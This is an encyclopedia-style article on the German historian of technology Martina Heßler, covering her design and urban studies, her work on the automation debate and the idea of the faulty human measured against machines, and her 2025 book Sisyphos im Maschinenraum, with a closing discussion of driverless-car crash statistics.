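# Martina Heßler, historian of technology: career, writings and views on AI

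## Education, university posts and early books

Martina Heßler is a German historian who has been professor of the history of technology at the Technical University of Darmstadt since 2019. Heßler works on the cultural history of technology, the history of objects and design, the growth and shrinking of industrial and car-making cities, and the relationship between humans and machines, according to the page for *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* published by the organisers of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis, a German non-fiction prize.

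That last field has brought Heßler into the public discussion of AI. *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* (Sisyphus in the Engine Room, 2025) is a history of the idea that humans are faulty and machines perfect. A reviewer in the *Besprechungsteil* (2025), the review pages of the journal *Technikgeschichte*, thinks the promise of machines superior to people in every respect is at least two centuries old and has reached a new high with the spread of AI. The jury of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis took the book as a call to keep asking what ever-smarter machines are for. Historians have no special way to tell whether today's machines will surpass people in every respect, but they can report who made that promise before and what came of it.

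Historians of technology study how technologies arise and how people use and understand them in their social setting. They have disagreed over how much attention the machines themselves deserve, a dispute Heßler (2009) summarises in *Ver„dinglichte“ Technikkritik* (roughly, "criticism of technology turned into things"). Older work dealt mainly with the origins, workings and production of artefacts. From the 1980s at the latest, historians turned to economic and social questions and then above all to cultural ones, and paid little attention to the objects. At the 1995 meeting of the Gesellschaft für Technikgeschichte, a scholarly society for the field, Akos Paulinyi complained that colleagues were diluting their subject. Around the same time, Joseph Corn systematically reviewed two journals, *Technology and Culture* and *History and Technology*, and found that contributors wrote very little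 about objects and a good deal about what others had said and written about them. Heßler shares the complaint but does not want to return to the older approach.

### Offenbach, Hamburg, Darmstadt

The traditional route to a German professorship is a doctorate followed by a habilitation, a second qualification that in the humanities usually means another book-length piece of research. By 2009 Heßler was a professor at the Hochschule für Gestaltung in Offenbach, an art and design school near Frankfurt.

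By 2012 Heßler held a chair at the Helmut-Schmidt-Universität in Hamburg. The online magazine Eurozine, in its author note *Martina Heßler*, calls it a chair in social, economic and technical history and gives Heßler's research field as the technology of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The Ministry of Defence finances the university, and most of the students, according to the university's *Welcome to the Chair of the History of Knowledge of Modern Societies*, are young officers. The chair now has the English name used in that title and a different holder.

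Heßler moved to Darmstadt in 2019. TU Darmstadt's staff list gives Heßler as head of the history of technology section, which also includes a research group under Kevin Liggieri, an assistant professor, and a project on the "culture of non-functioning" funded by the DFG, the main German research funder. The section also plans a conference on this theme in March 2027, according to a call for papers in TU Darmstadt's *News from the section "History of Technology"*. Its topic is technology that does not work, and whether to regard it as a nuisance, a source of new expertise or the new normal.

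*Technikemotionen* (2020), a volume on the feelings people have about technology, appeared a year after the move. The bookseller Schweitzer Online (2020) describes it as a contribution to the history of emotions and the history of technology, and says historians in both fields had largely ignored the subject.

### A city without cinemas

Heßler wrote about household technology in *Mrs. Modern Woman* before turning to the belief that cities make people inventive. In *Die kreative Stadt* ("The Creative City"), Heßler (2007) traced the reinvention of this topos, the subtitle's term for a stock idea that writers reuse. The German National Library files the book under technology centre, creativity and Munich, which suggests that the reinvention took place in Munich.

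*Wissenschaftsstädte* ("Science Cities"), an article on the same theme, shows how the belief worked in practice through the example of the so-called Science City of the electrical company Siemens in Munich-Neuperlach. The creators of such places copied the meeting places, restaurants and cafés that bring people into conversation in a real city, but left out the housing, the cinema and the theatre. Heßler describes the result as an "urban mode of knowledge production", where "urban" refers to a very stylised model of a city that has become a tool for getting more scientific and technical knowledge out of the people who work there.

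If cities produce ideas because people with quite different business keep running into each other, then a research site where nobody lives or comes for an evening at the theatre has lost much of what was supposed to produce them. A case study like Heßler's can establish what planners took a city to be, but finding out whether the cafés led to more inventions would require a comparison with laboratories that had no cafés.

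Heßler had already studied Siemens to answer a different question. Cities both mix people and keep them apart, and writers on the "European city" often treat this tension between public and private spheres as its defining feature. *Integrierte oder fragmentierte Räume* ("Integrated or Fragmented Spaces"; Heßler, 2006) examines this tension in the company's districts in Berlin and Munich. A company district is a good test case because it lies within the city but belongs to an employer, who can decide how far to open it to others.

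The Munich work is about where people believed invention comes from and what they built because of that belief. Neither study is about a machine, which may surprise readers who know Heßler through her work on AI.

### The tyre sofa

In 2009 the journal *Technikgeschichte* published an issue on technology and design, *Technik und Design*. Heßler wrote the introduction and an article on criticism embodied in objects.

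The article centres on a sofa made of old car tyres and jute. Students at the Offenbach school, where Heßler was later a professor, built it in the 1970s. They also made cupboards out of tea chests and lamps out of offset printing plates from the scrapyard. Heßler asks what such things reveal about a society's relationship to technology, and argues that they express it in two ways at once. They express it physically, through their material, feel, smell, shape and construction. They also express it by convention, because people associate scrap with rubbish heaps, and the designers counted on that association. Heßler takes this pairing from the historian of science Lorraine Daston, who had objected both to treating things as mere signs and to treating them as mere facts. Heßler adds that a thing's material limits what people can read into it, a claim that matters a good deal later in the article.

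The students were responding to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, which had warned that raw materials would run out. Environmental policy at the time focused on emissions, but designers focused on products because they thought short-lived, fashionable, unrepairable goods were a large part of the problem. In 1974 the International Design Centre in Berlin held a competition called "Product and Environment". The organisers recalled the oil crisis and the Sunday driving bans. They blamed industrial society and its technology for the crisis, so they did not want technical solutions such as energy-saving lamps. Fourteen of the forty-two entries won prizes. The winners included a container to keep milk fresh for ninety days, which seems a fairly technical solution, and a recycled paper, on which the organisers printed the catalogue.

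The Offenbach group, Des-In, was among the prizewinners. It had grown out of classes on environmental problems around Jochen Gros, a professor at the school, and lasted until 1980. Its members worked from three principles. The first, "Cheap is beautiful", was the most provocative, since the group detested cheap goods in the ordinary sense. By "cheap" they meant a low total cost to society, counting raw materials, the product and its disposal, whatever the shop price. The second was the "new ornament", which they hoped would make frugality a pleasure. Raised letters on a metal suitcase made it sturdier and were also supposed to be fun, and a radio in a cheap tin case was covered in numerals and letters. The third was to move production into many small workshops. They were more realistic about this than their reputation suggests, conceding that plugs and cables would still come from factories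 and only the lamp itself would be made by hand. Their 1977 exhibition had building instructions beside the objects and workbenches where visitors could try the instructions out.

The furniture changed very little in West German homes. Part of the reason was surely the association with rubbish. Even the group could at first picture its lamp only in the cellar or, at best, in the kitchen. But if association had been the whole difficulty, a change in fashion would have removed it, and fashion did change. By the time Heßler was writing, a used look had become a sign of cool. Old tyres, however, are still hard and still smell, and jute still scratches. This is what Heßler means by the limits that material sets. For contrast they bring in the Freitag bag, which its makers cut from old lorry tarpaulin and which people carry with some pride; it does not smell and is not rough to the touch. (Heßler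 adds that the bag does not betray where its material comes from. That is doubtful, since the lettering of the old tarpaulin is a good part of its charm.)

The contrast is a persuasive argument against treating objects purely as symbols, but the evidence about users is thinner. Heßler infers the discomfort from the materials and writes "presumably" about what most people would have thought of having such furniture in their living rooms. She includes no account from anyone who sat on the sofa. Her reading of the furniture as criticism also relies heavily on written sources, and would be much less certain if based on the sofa alone. Des-In explained its work in the competition catalogue, and a 1977 diploma thesis by Lothar Müller describes the group's view of its products as statements.

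Scholars disagree about how much the movement mattered. The design historian Gert Selle dismissed it as no alternative for society as a whole, and Wolfgang Kraushaar, writing on the protest movement of 1968, found a romantic streak in its hostility to technology. Thomas Hauffe granted that groups like Des-In had not swayed the big manufacturers but thought they had made users more receptive to their ideas. Heßler supposes that the movement mainly influenced designers who trained in that decade, which is plausible but unproven.

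In Heßler's account, the ecological designers of the 1980s no longer opposed consumption. They considered a product's whole life, from manufacture to disposal, and wanted it to compete with ordinary goods on price, comfort and appearance. Environmental protection came to rely largely on technical improvements, such as catalytic converters in cars or spray cans without CFCs, the sort of remedy that the organisers in 1974 had found insufficient. By 2009 a buyer usually could not see, smell or feel that a product was sustainable. Heßler also takes this as evidence that society accepted technical solutions as a matter of course, since designers put advanced technology into green products and saw no need to display it.

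The method looks weakest here, both to sceptics and to others who interpret objects this way, because it treats both displaying and concealing technology as expressions of an attitude. It is hard to say what a product would have to look like to contradict the interpretation. Heßler does have support beyond the objects themselves. The historian Michael Bess had studied the environmental movement in France since the 1960s and found that its radical aims were diluted as it won mass acceptance. The result was what Bess calls a "light-green society", which combines growth and technology with a measure of restraint.

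### The textbook of 2012

*Kulturgeschichte der Technik* ("A Cultural History of Technology") appeared in 2012 in a series of historical introductions from the publisher Campus. In the 217-page book, Heßler introduces the field's subject matter and approaches, and argues for a cultural history of technology that also considers future developments. A definition by Wolfgang Ruppert, which she quoted in a 2009 article, gives an idea of what "cultural history" covers here. Under this definition, a cultural historian of everyday things studies how they come about, how people use them, and the images, rituals and meanings that surround them. In that article, Heßler found this programme valuable but incomplete because it left out the thing itself, including its weight and smell.

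Campus supplied original documents to go with the book. One of them is *Machines without men* (1946), an article in the American magazine *Fortune* about factories that would run without workers. Heßler turned next to the automatic factory and what people thought it showed about human beings.

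## Research on automation and the comparison of humans with machines

The Canadians Eric W. Leaver and John J. Brown, who wrote the 1946 *Fortune* article, admired machines that could see, hear and feel better than people. Heßler came to their article through an interest in how far automation can go. In 2014, Heßler published a study of Volkswagen's Hall 54 and the limits of automation in the 1980s. In *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* ("The Replacement of Humans?"), Heßler (2015) returned to the automation debate, the public argument of the 1950s and 1960s about what automatic factories would do to workers and to the standing of human beings.

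### The automation debate in West Germany

The debate began in the United States, where the Senate held hearings on automation in 1955. In 1956 workers at the Standard Motor Company in Coventry went on strike over automation, in what people called the "revolt against the robots". West Germans joined the debate at an odd time, when their economy was booming and they had just gained the five-day week. By 1961 they had full employment. Their factories had very little automation, so they mostly argued about American examples.

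Fear for jobs played a part in the automation debate of the 1950s, but Heßler thinks the debate was so heated because the computer, which many then called an "electronic brain", seemed to threaten the special position of humans. That position had rested on the mind ever since Descartes compared the human body to a machine but exempted the mind. Hans Luther, a former chancellor, recalled the dinosaurs' huge bodies and tiny heads and wondered whether humans might die out from the same disproportion. Heßler therefore treats the 1950s as a turning point in a dispute that goes back to the machine-breakers of early industrialisation.

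Heßler drew on the journal of the Association of German Engineers (VDI), the trade unions' monthly, the proceedings of union and church conferences, and newspapers and magazines such as *Der Spiegel* and *Die Zeit*. Heßler also used the books that everyone in the debate cited. Engineers preferred the American automation engineer John Diebold, while trade unionists preferred the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had predicted mass unemployment. Nearly all of these sources come from people who wrote about factories but did not work in them.

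Heßler also had a programme in mind, a historical anthropology of technology (*Technikanthropologie*). Historians taking this approach ask how people at a given time understood the relationship between humans and machines, who assigned humans which place in a technical world, and how those ideas changed. Philosophers such as Arnold Gehlen had defined human beings as creatures that by their nature depend on technology. Heßler declines to define human beings and treats such definitions as historical sources to be explained.

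In the 1950s some engineers wrote openly that machines were faster, steadier and more exact than people, and did not tire. Diebold found human beings "rather inadequately constructed" for industrial work. A contributor to the VDI journal in 1956 described the ideal factory as a plant that someone starts with one button and stops with another, and thought that human inspectors violated this principle. As late as 1967, the Brockhaus encyclopaedia's first entry on automation listed the limits of human performance as a main reason for it, along with rising expectations of living standards. The next edition omitted this sentence.

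According to Heßler, the engineers soon changed their argument. They now promised that automation would free workers from drudgery and turn the servant of the machine into its master. Siegfried Balke, the minister for nuclear affairs, assured readers of the VDI journal that mechanical creatures would not dethrone their makers. (Balke also remarked, rather drily, that speakers on festive occasions always bow to the human spirit and insist that man is at the centre of everything.)

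Heßler attributes the change to the engineers' situation after the war. West Germans had experienced mechanised warfare and industrial killing and knew about the atomic bomb, and engineers complained in their journal that they were sitting in the dock. They could not comfortably announce that the next invention would make human beings superfluous. Presenting the worker as master was a good answer to the charge, and educated readers already knew the master and the servant from the Gospel of Luke and from Hegel. The engineers also reversed a complaint these readers knew from Marx, that the factory worker had become an appendage of the machine.

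This account of motives is convincing, but the change was less orderly than Heßler suggests. Heßler's own footnotes show that Anton Steeger, an engineer Heßler quotes repeatedly, wrote in 1956 that human reactions could often no longer keep up with machines. Eight pages later in the same article, Steeger promised that automation would make people masters again. In 1957 Steeger wrote that the aim of automation was to run as many operations as possible without people. So for at least one engineer, the two arguments did not come one after the other. The tone may also have changed because engineers no longer expected factories without workers. At a meeting of the List Society in Frankfurt in 1960, Clodwig Kapferer observed that talk had moved from full automation to "small automation".

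The engineers' humanism also conflicted with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Cyberneticists looked for what humans and machines have in common and thought of both as units that process information. One of them, Abraham Moles, thought it did not matter whether the elements of a system were people or devices. The engineers' defence of automation depended on the difference between humans and machines.

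Trade unionists spent less time on such questions. They did not oppose automation as such, but wanted a say over wages, retraining and working hours. Some shared the engineers' hopes and looked forward to a "worker-engineer" in place of the factory drudge. Others were sceptical. Günter Friedrichs conceded in 1968 that automation might free people for creative work in the long run, but cited Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead.

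Engineers imagined workers in dinner jackets, but journalists and sociologists saw the master of the machine as a bored person waiting for something to go wrong. *Der Spiegel* reported that some firms let their staff play table tennis or breed fish in private aquariums, and that men at the Klöckner works wanted to go home in a sweat-soaked shirt rather than press buttons all day. The philosopher Günther Anders summed up their attitude as "I sweat, therefore I am". Shorter hours did not reassure everyone either. Hannah Arendt feared a society of workers without work, the only activity it still understood, and the economist Edgar Salin doubted that millions of people could live in leisure at all.

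Heßler concludes that the argument about factories was also about the place of human beings beside technology, and that the engineers' passion for the subject makes sense only in light of the war. Heßler does not claim to have shown what happened on the shop floor. Workers who kept their jobs were apparently less unhappy than the press and the unions suggested, though they presumably did not feel like masters and creators either. Nobody had yet written the history of the workers who did not fit the new type and were replaced by machines.

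### From the animal to the machine

Heßler next returned to Diebold's remark, which takes up one line of the 2015 article, instead of writing that history. The remark became the title of an essay, "Recht unzureichend konstruiert" ("Rather Inadequately Constructed"), published in November 2015 in the *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine") issue of the Viennese magazine *Wespennest*.

The essay starts with an acquaintance's father, an accountant who distrusted the computers when they arrived in his office and checked all their sums on paper. Hardly anyone would do that with a pocket calculator now. If the result is wrong, we assume that somebody pressed the wrong key. Heßler asks how this assumption became so natural, and begins with the word "error". An error is a departure from some standard, so people can only be faulty in comparison with something. The Bible compares them with God,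 and a long line of philosophers compared them with animals.

These philosophers described humans as deficient beings, creatures that lack natural equipment and have to make up for it. The idea is at least as old as Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Epimetheus gives fur, claws and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so Prometheus has to bring them fire. Johann Gottfried Herder revived it in the late eighteenth century. He described humans as the most orphaned children of nature, naked, without instincts and at the mercy of every stronger animal, but he refused to believe that these defects could be the character of the species. He considered humans the most privileged animals because instinct does not tie them to one way of life and they can use language and reason to develop.

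In the twentieth century, Gehlen repeated the description almost word for word but gave technology a much larger part in the remedy. In his account, tools replace organs that people lack or extend those they have. Humans have no wings, so they build aeroplanes and fly further than any bird. Gehlen did not find this humiliating, since people create what they use. He also drew the harsher conclusion, which Heßler mentions only in a later article, that such an unfinished creature needs discipline and direction from above.

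Anders, who like the engineers was writing in the 1950s, called Gehlen's kind of satisfaction Promethean pride, the pride people take in having made things by their own efforts. He thought it was being replaced by Promethean shame, which people feel before their own products because the products are better made than they are. His main evidence is a diary entry about a visit to a technical exhibition, where an acquaintance fell strangely silent in front of the machines and murmured something about what they could do. This evidence is slender, since Anders inferred the shame from the man's behaviour.

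In the essay, Heßler retells at some length a second story from Anders. According to Anders, the Americans took a decision away from General MacArthur during the Korean War and gave it to an "electric brain", whose answer was also more humane. Anders called this an epochal defeat for humanity. Heßler adds in the later article that nobody has ever proved the story.

Heßler is interested in how people, since the nineteenth century and especially since the middle of the twentieth, have come to measure themselves less against animals and more against machines. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, commentators explained that Kasparov had been nervous and the computer had not. Heßler's most troubling example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that military robots could kill more ethically than soldiers because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge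 and follow clearly defined rules. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou objected that exact obedience to mechanical rules is a very strange idea of ethics. Heßler agrees, and finds Arkin's argument more than frightening in view of German history.

Heßler argues that people keep measuring themselves against machines because they apparently cannot think about themselves without comparing themselves to something, and in a technical culture the machine is the most readily available comparison. Heßler asks whether this comparison has perhaps become unavoidable, but leaves the question open. Heßler is firmer in arguing that once technology is the standard, whatever machines cannot yet do is regarded as truly human, and that this is often also the troublesome part of us, such as bodily weakness, emotion and unpredictability.

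To show how absurd the comparison is, Heßler imagines machines describing humans from their own point of view. They would have to feel inferior too, since computers could only write standardised texts such as simple sports reports and would despair at the complexity of a human conversation. Computers now converse fluently and write far more than sports reports. Heßler had said, however, that the thought experiment was not meant to prove humans superior. If anything, the dated examples support the worry about defining humans by what machines cannot do, since anyone who defined people by their conversation in 2015 would have needed a new definition within a few years.

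### Faulty, but not sinful

Heßler continued to work on the idea of the human as a deficient being. The programme of a conference at the HBK Essen (2022), an art college, lists Heßler's talk "The End of the Modern Deficient Being?" Heßler's article "Faulty constructions" appeared a year later in *Faktor Mensch* ("The Human Factor"), a yearbook edited by Alpsancar, Friedrich and colleagues (2023). Its title is a phrase that Anders used in English. The article sets out how being faulty compared with a machine differs from older ways of being imperfect, a distinction the essay had only sketched.

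In Christian teaching, a sinner offends against God and carries original sin from birth. Error concerns what people believe, and philosophers of knowledge still ask whether anyone can ever rule it out. Natural deficiency concerns how an animal without fur or claws survives. Unlike these ideas, the idea of the faulty human depends on machines. It treats as faults traits that nobody had much minded before, such as slowness, irregularity and tiredness. A craftsman's work was always irregular, and people could value it for that. Irregularity became a fault when the work had to fit a standardised process with a right and a wrong result.

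The remedy also differs. In Herder's account, humans make up for their weakness with language and reason, which other animals lack, and so rise above them. When a worker looks slow beside a machine, the remedy is a machine, which raises output but may displace the worker. Heßler points out that this is circular, because people identify the fault by technical criteria and then naturally find that technology is best at correcting it.

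Engineers, technicians and entrepreneurs, rather than philosophers, produced this picture of the faulty human. They did so in passing, over some two hundred years, while trying to make things run smoothly. Heßler calls it a "lifeworld" figure, borrowing from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, for whom the lifeworld is what people take for granted and do not examine. She claims only a family resemblance between the faulty human and the deficient being, in Wittgenstein's sense of overlapping features without a common core. In both cases people compare themselves with something else, find their bodies inadequate and expect that compensation will raise them above where they started. The claim is hard to fault because it is modest, but its modesty also means that it explains little about how the newer idea of the faulty human arose.

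Heßler also disagrees with Anders on this point. Anders deplored the shame but accepted its cause, the superiority of the machines. Most defenders of humanity do something similar when they list what computers will never manage. Heßler prefers to question the measurement, because it makes people failures by standards made for machines.

The argument works better for tiredness, which is a defect only relative to a task, than for wrong sums. Admirers of Charles Babbage's calculating machine in the 1830s complained of 3,700 errors in forty sets of mathematical tables. Those figures were wrong by the rules of arithmetic, and would have been wrong even if Babbage had never thought of a machine. Heßler would probably reply that the important step is the leap from wrong figures to faulty people, and the quoted sources do make that leap with some relish. But that reply concedes that part of the complaint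 was true.

Heßler's other new claim is that each technical extension of human powers, meant as a remedy for human limits, brings out new limits that call for more technology. The example is the car. Drivers enjoyed the added power so much that a writer in a motoring magazine joked in 1961 that "Müller" had turned into "Müller 220". However, they misjudged the new high speeds and reacted too slowly for them. Legislators and manufacturers responded with rules, penalties and safer cars, and later with systems that watch the driver or brake harder than a foot can. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan had made a related point when he described every technical extension as a kind of amputation, as when the car carries people further and leaves their feet idle.

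It is less clear whether this spiral has to go on. One could read the same history as a series of partial successes, in which seat belts and better brakes solved real problems with tolerable drawbacks. Heßler shows that new faults appeared, but she does not show that they were as bad as the old ones.

### The handbook of 2020

Between the essay and "Faulty constructions", Heßler turned the 2015 programme into a reference work, *Technikanthropologie* (Heßler and Liggieri 2020), with several dozen contributors and nearly 600 pages. According to the publisher's description, it is meant to give an overview of the approaches, methods and subjects of a historical anthropology of technology, including its main thinkers since the early modern period. The volume takes an interdisciplinary approach to how people have treated humans and machines as a problem. Its entries cover Descartes, Gehlen and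 Anders, the cyborg and the prosthesis, and how technology has changed ordinary activities such as sleeping, calculating, deciding and loving.

In the introduction, the editors start from a mismatch between theory and public debate. Theorists had spent half a century abandoning the idea of "the human", by which they meant the autonomous subject, the person who governs their own life. Michel Foucault saw this figure vanishing like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea, and posthumanists came to regard even the question of what humans are as too centred on humans. Yet in the debate about digital technology, the public fears losing this same autonomous subject.

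The editors think the fear has a concrete basis. People record their bodily functions with sports watches and adjust their behaviour to the figures. Care homes use robots, some people in Japan have "relationships" with virtual friends, and at work machines already make decisions and give instructions. All this affects how people understand friendship, work and themselves. Some worry about dehumanisation, while others look forward to becoming cyborgs.

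In the editors' view, none of this is new, because every wave of technology has challenged people to redefine themselves. Eighteenth-century automata raised doubts about what counts as alive, and nineteenth-century factories seemed to degrade the people in them. This history is a useful corrective to the belief that such questions are recent. But we cannot use a pattern that fits every technology to judge whether the present one is different, and Heßler had argued in 2015 that the electronic brain was different because it encroached on the mind. The two positions are compatible only if some waves challenge people's view of themselves more deeply than others, and we would then need a way to measure that depth.

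The handbook also shows how much Heßler's question had changed. In the 2015 article, the faulty human was one theme in a debate about replacement, and it disappeared as engineers became more tactful. By 2020, "Replacement" and "Faulty Humans" were separate entries, both by Heßler, who also wrote the entries on machines and on work. Heßler was still studying replacement, and *Überflüssigwerden, reparieren und ermächtigen* (Heßler, 2020) treats becoming superfluous, repairing and empowering as facets of the talk about replacing humans. But a person can be faulty without being replaced, as when a lane assistant corrects a driver, and this took the research well beyond the factory.

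Public attitudes had also changed. Heßler opened the 2015 article with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had called for a new humanism in a 2014 prize speech, and described him as rather a lone voice in digital society. Five years later, Heßler and Liggieri reported that many people were asking, with some anxiety, what a human being is.

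## The argument of "Sisyphos im Maschinenraum" and its critics

In a footnote to "Faulty constructions", Heßler left the faults of the machines themselves to a book then in progress. C.H. Beck in Munich published it in 2025 as *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum*. Heßler writes that the book began with astonishment, less at human failings than at how often people promise that machines will end them. For example, a Japanese hotel owner said his reception robots had unbeatable manners. The operator of a robot café in New York was delighted that robots never need the toilet, and the robots' manufacturer pointed out that nobody has to tip them.

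Heßler takes such remarks seriously, though they are easy to dismiss as advertising, because people repeat them so casually and because anyone who thought them through would have to prefer a world run entirely by machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec did imagine a world without people, and apparently regretted little about it.

### A standard, a fault and a remedy

Heßler starts from an earlier argument of her own, that something is an error only relative to an idea of what is right. Since the early nineteenth century, people have often taken that idea from machines, which makes humans look faulty and machines look like the remedy.

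Heßler argues that we need to explain how machines came to look like the obvious answer to human faults every time, since an employer could also let a tired worker rest. She does not accept the usual explanation for why we have so many machines, which is that people noticed they were slow and careless and built something better.

The last step of the argument gives the book its title. As with the car, every remedy brings new faults, so people keep repairing, supervising and adding machinery. Heßler likens them to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push a stone up a hill for ever. Her Sisyphus works in an engine room, which stands for the whole world because nearly everything people do now depends on technology that someone has to keep running. She also compares mechanisation to a drug that people came to need and that kept causing new problems.

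### From the spinning mill to the lie detector

Heßler links sex robots to industrial production, and calculating machines to lie detectors, through a shared ideal. For the people who built or praised these devices, the mechanical machine stood for order, regularity and reliability, and they carried that ideal from one area of life to the next.

In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), the Scottish chemist Andrew Ure praised textile machines because they produced more cheaply and precisely than the human hand and removed the irregularity of human work, which he feared could damage the whole system. The complaint hardly changed afterwards. In "Faulty constructions", Heßler quotes Carl Dolezalek, a production engineer who wrote in 1938 that removing people from mass production also removes their errors. A 1974 article in the engineers' journal listed human inadequacies, including laziness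 and mental sluggishness. In 2015 engineers were still promising a "smart factory" in which human error would be impossible.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage made the same complaint about arithmetic. In 1822 he wrote to the president of the Royal Society about the "evil" of errors in printed tables. He had found five hundred in a single work, and blamed inattention. Twelve years later the science writer Dionysius Lardner declared that calling Babbage's machine, which was never completed, infallible understated its merits. Some contemporaries already objected, doubting whether anyone could calculate properly without human care and good judgment about the result.

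After the Second World War, distrust of people's calculations extended to their decisions. Heßler draws on Paul Erickson and other historians, who described a "cold war rationality" among American scholars such as the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the strategist Herman Kahn. These scholars regarded emotional and inconsistent decision-makers as a danger in a world with nuclear weapons. They wanted decisions to follow fixed rules, which a computer might apply better than a person. Doubts grew from the 1980s, but the image of the cool, objective computer persisted.

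West German drivers came under suspicion at about the same time, when car ownership first became widespread. Writers in the magazine of the ADAC, the German automobile club, complained of drivers' unnoticed poor eyesight, tiredness and bad manners. The club's vice-president promised in 1957 that automated driving would be precise and free of error. In 1962 a doctor wrote in the magazine that human inadequacy set painful limits on this most brilliant means of transport. In 1987 the magazine reported on Prometheus, a research project that was to help drivers because they made far too many mistakes. According to "Faulty constructions", experts had since the 1960s been rejecting the simple view that drivers cause most accidents, but this had little effect on drivers' reputation.

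The remaining settings are further from the workplace. Sellers of machine companions promise friends who are always there and never in a bad mood. The lie detector is supposed to be a "truth machine" that catches the human fault of dishonesty. People had long admired machines outside the factory. The chess-playing "Turk" of 1769, for example, was famous as an automaton, although a man hidden inside played the chess.

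This range is impressive, but it strains the argument. A slow worker or a tired driver falls short of what the machinery requires, but a liar does not. People condemned lying long before lie detectors existed, so the detector is a new remedy for an old fault. Moodiness in friends is also an old fault. People in all these settings clearly have faith in the machine as the remedy, but it is much easier to see how the machine is also the standard in the mill than at the police station.

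### When the machine became the problem

Heßler finds a turning point in human factors research, the field that Americans founded in the Second World War to fit machines to the limits of their operators. These researchers had no doubt that people were limited and made mistakes, but they also saw that machines had become so complex that they overwhelmed their operators. They concluded that designers had to scale the machines back until a person could operate them.

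If a pilot keeps pulling the wrong one of two identical levers, someone who takes the cockpit as given will see a careless pilot and may want to automate the lever, while someone who takes the pilot as given will see a badly designed cockpit. They are judging the same mistake by different standards. This supports Heßler's starting point rather well, because here people who worked with machines every day changed the standard themselves and began to find different faults.

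The older picture survived for some decades. Contributors to the engineers' journal kept complaining about human faults until around 1980, when they turned mainly to breakdowns, maintenance and repair. Heßler's last long chapter covers the faults of machines since the 1970s, including software and AI. The people in it spend their time looking after unreliable equipment. Some of them have medical implants, and it can be horrifying for a patient when an implant breaks down.

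After all this, the idea of the perfect machine should have been outdated, and Heßler does call the faulty human a figure of yesterday. But that idea came back, most recently with AI.

### Three names for faith in technology

Others had criticised this faith before Heßler, and the first chapter compares the names they gave it. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined "technological fix" in the mid-1960s as a recommendation, but others soon used the term as a reproach. He believed that engineers could repair social and political problems quickly and cheaply, while social scientists only kept looking for causes. He claimed, for instance, that air conditioners and televisions in poor districts would prevent race riots.

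The writer Evgeny Morozov used "solutionism" as a criticism from the start. A solutionist recasts a complicated situation as a well-defined problem that the right algorithm can solve. Morozov went further than Weinberg's critics and argued that many of these problems are not problems at all. He wrote in 2013 that inefficiency and ambiguity can be virtues in disguise.

Weinberg's and Morozov's terms describe what happens to problems, while "technochauvinism", from the computer scientist and journalist Meredith Broussard, also describes what happens to people. A technochauvinist believes that computers are better than human beings and therefore wants to use them for everything, assuming that a mathematical machine must be neutral. Heßler prefers this term because it captures the contempt for human beings that accompanies praise of the machine. Since those who express this contempt are human,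 they make themselves contemptible too. The term still allows for the fact that machines do some things better.

Broussard and Morozov date the attitude to the last few decades and locate it partly in Silicon Valley. Heßler thinks this drastically shortens its history and narrows its geography. Other historians have found that by the end of the nineteenth century it was common sense to expect technical solutions to social and political problems. Heßler traces the attitude back further, to the time of Ure and Babbage.

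The earlier date is convincing for the contempt but less so for the belief that machines are better at everything. Ure thought they were better at making textiles, which is a narrower claim. To date the general belief that early, Heßler needs examples of the same argument from many fields in the same period, but much of the evidence from outside the factory and the calculating room dates from after 1945. Broussard could reasonably answer that she was describing beliefs about computers, which did not exist when Ure was writing.

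### The last "bug"

Chris Urmson, the former chief developer of Google's self-driving cars, called human beings the last "bug" in the system. The word implies that road traffic is like software that would run properly once drivers were removed. In her introduction, Heßler lists the remark among recent promises of a world without errors, and mentions that people keep predicting a sharp fall in road deaths despite frequent setbacks.

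The setbacks look smaller now. Google's project became the company Waymo, which had covered 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Kusano and colleagues compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Across eleven types of crash, they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Teoh and colleagues (2026) put Waymo's rate of involvement in crashes serious enough for a police report 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, summarises both studies and adds that in the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while the ratio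 for human drivers is one to one.

All this supports an objection that people in Heßler's audiences have often made, that engineers have been right for two hundred years to say that people are imprecise, break rules, lie and get tired, while machines do not. Heßler does not dispute that a pocket calculator is faster and more reliable than a person, but declines to measure humans against machines in the book because every new measurement repeats the habit under examination. Heßler asks instead who drew the comparison, how they valued the difference and what they wanted from it. In an interview with Scharf, *Design Shows That Machines Aren't Flawless*, Heßler said that "better" usually means more efficient, productive, precise or fast, and that we should ask whether we need those values in every situation. A calculator may calculate better than we do, Heßler argued, but whether care homes need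 robots is a separate question.

This is a good answer to the hotel owner. Constant politeness is a strange thing to want from a receptionist, and it helps to notice that somebody chose it as the standard. It also answers Urmson's choice of word well, since a low crash rate does not make the people in other cars defects. But it does not rebut the crash figures. Pedestrians' wish not to be run over is a human standard, not one taken from machines, and the driverless car does better by it even if we refuse to measure.

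Heßler's questions are still useful for reading the crash figures, because the figures depend on how a crash is defined. One sign of a serious crash is that a vehicle had to be towed. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated car is usually stationary when the other hits it. This is because operators tow any car that cannot resume driving by itself, damaged or not. More than half of the driverless cars that crashed were also empty, so they had no passengers who could be injured. Jang attributes about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity to this. The automated cars still have lower crash rates, but asking what exactly they are better at makes those rates easier to understand.

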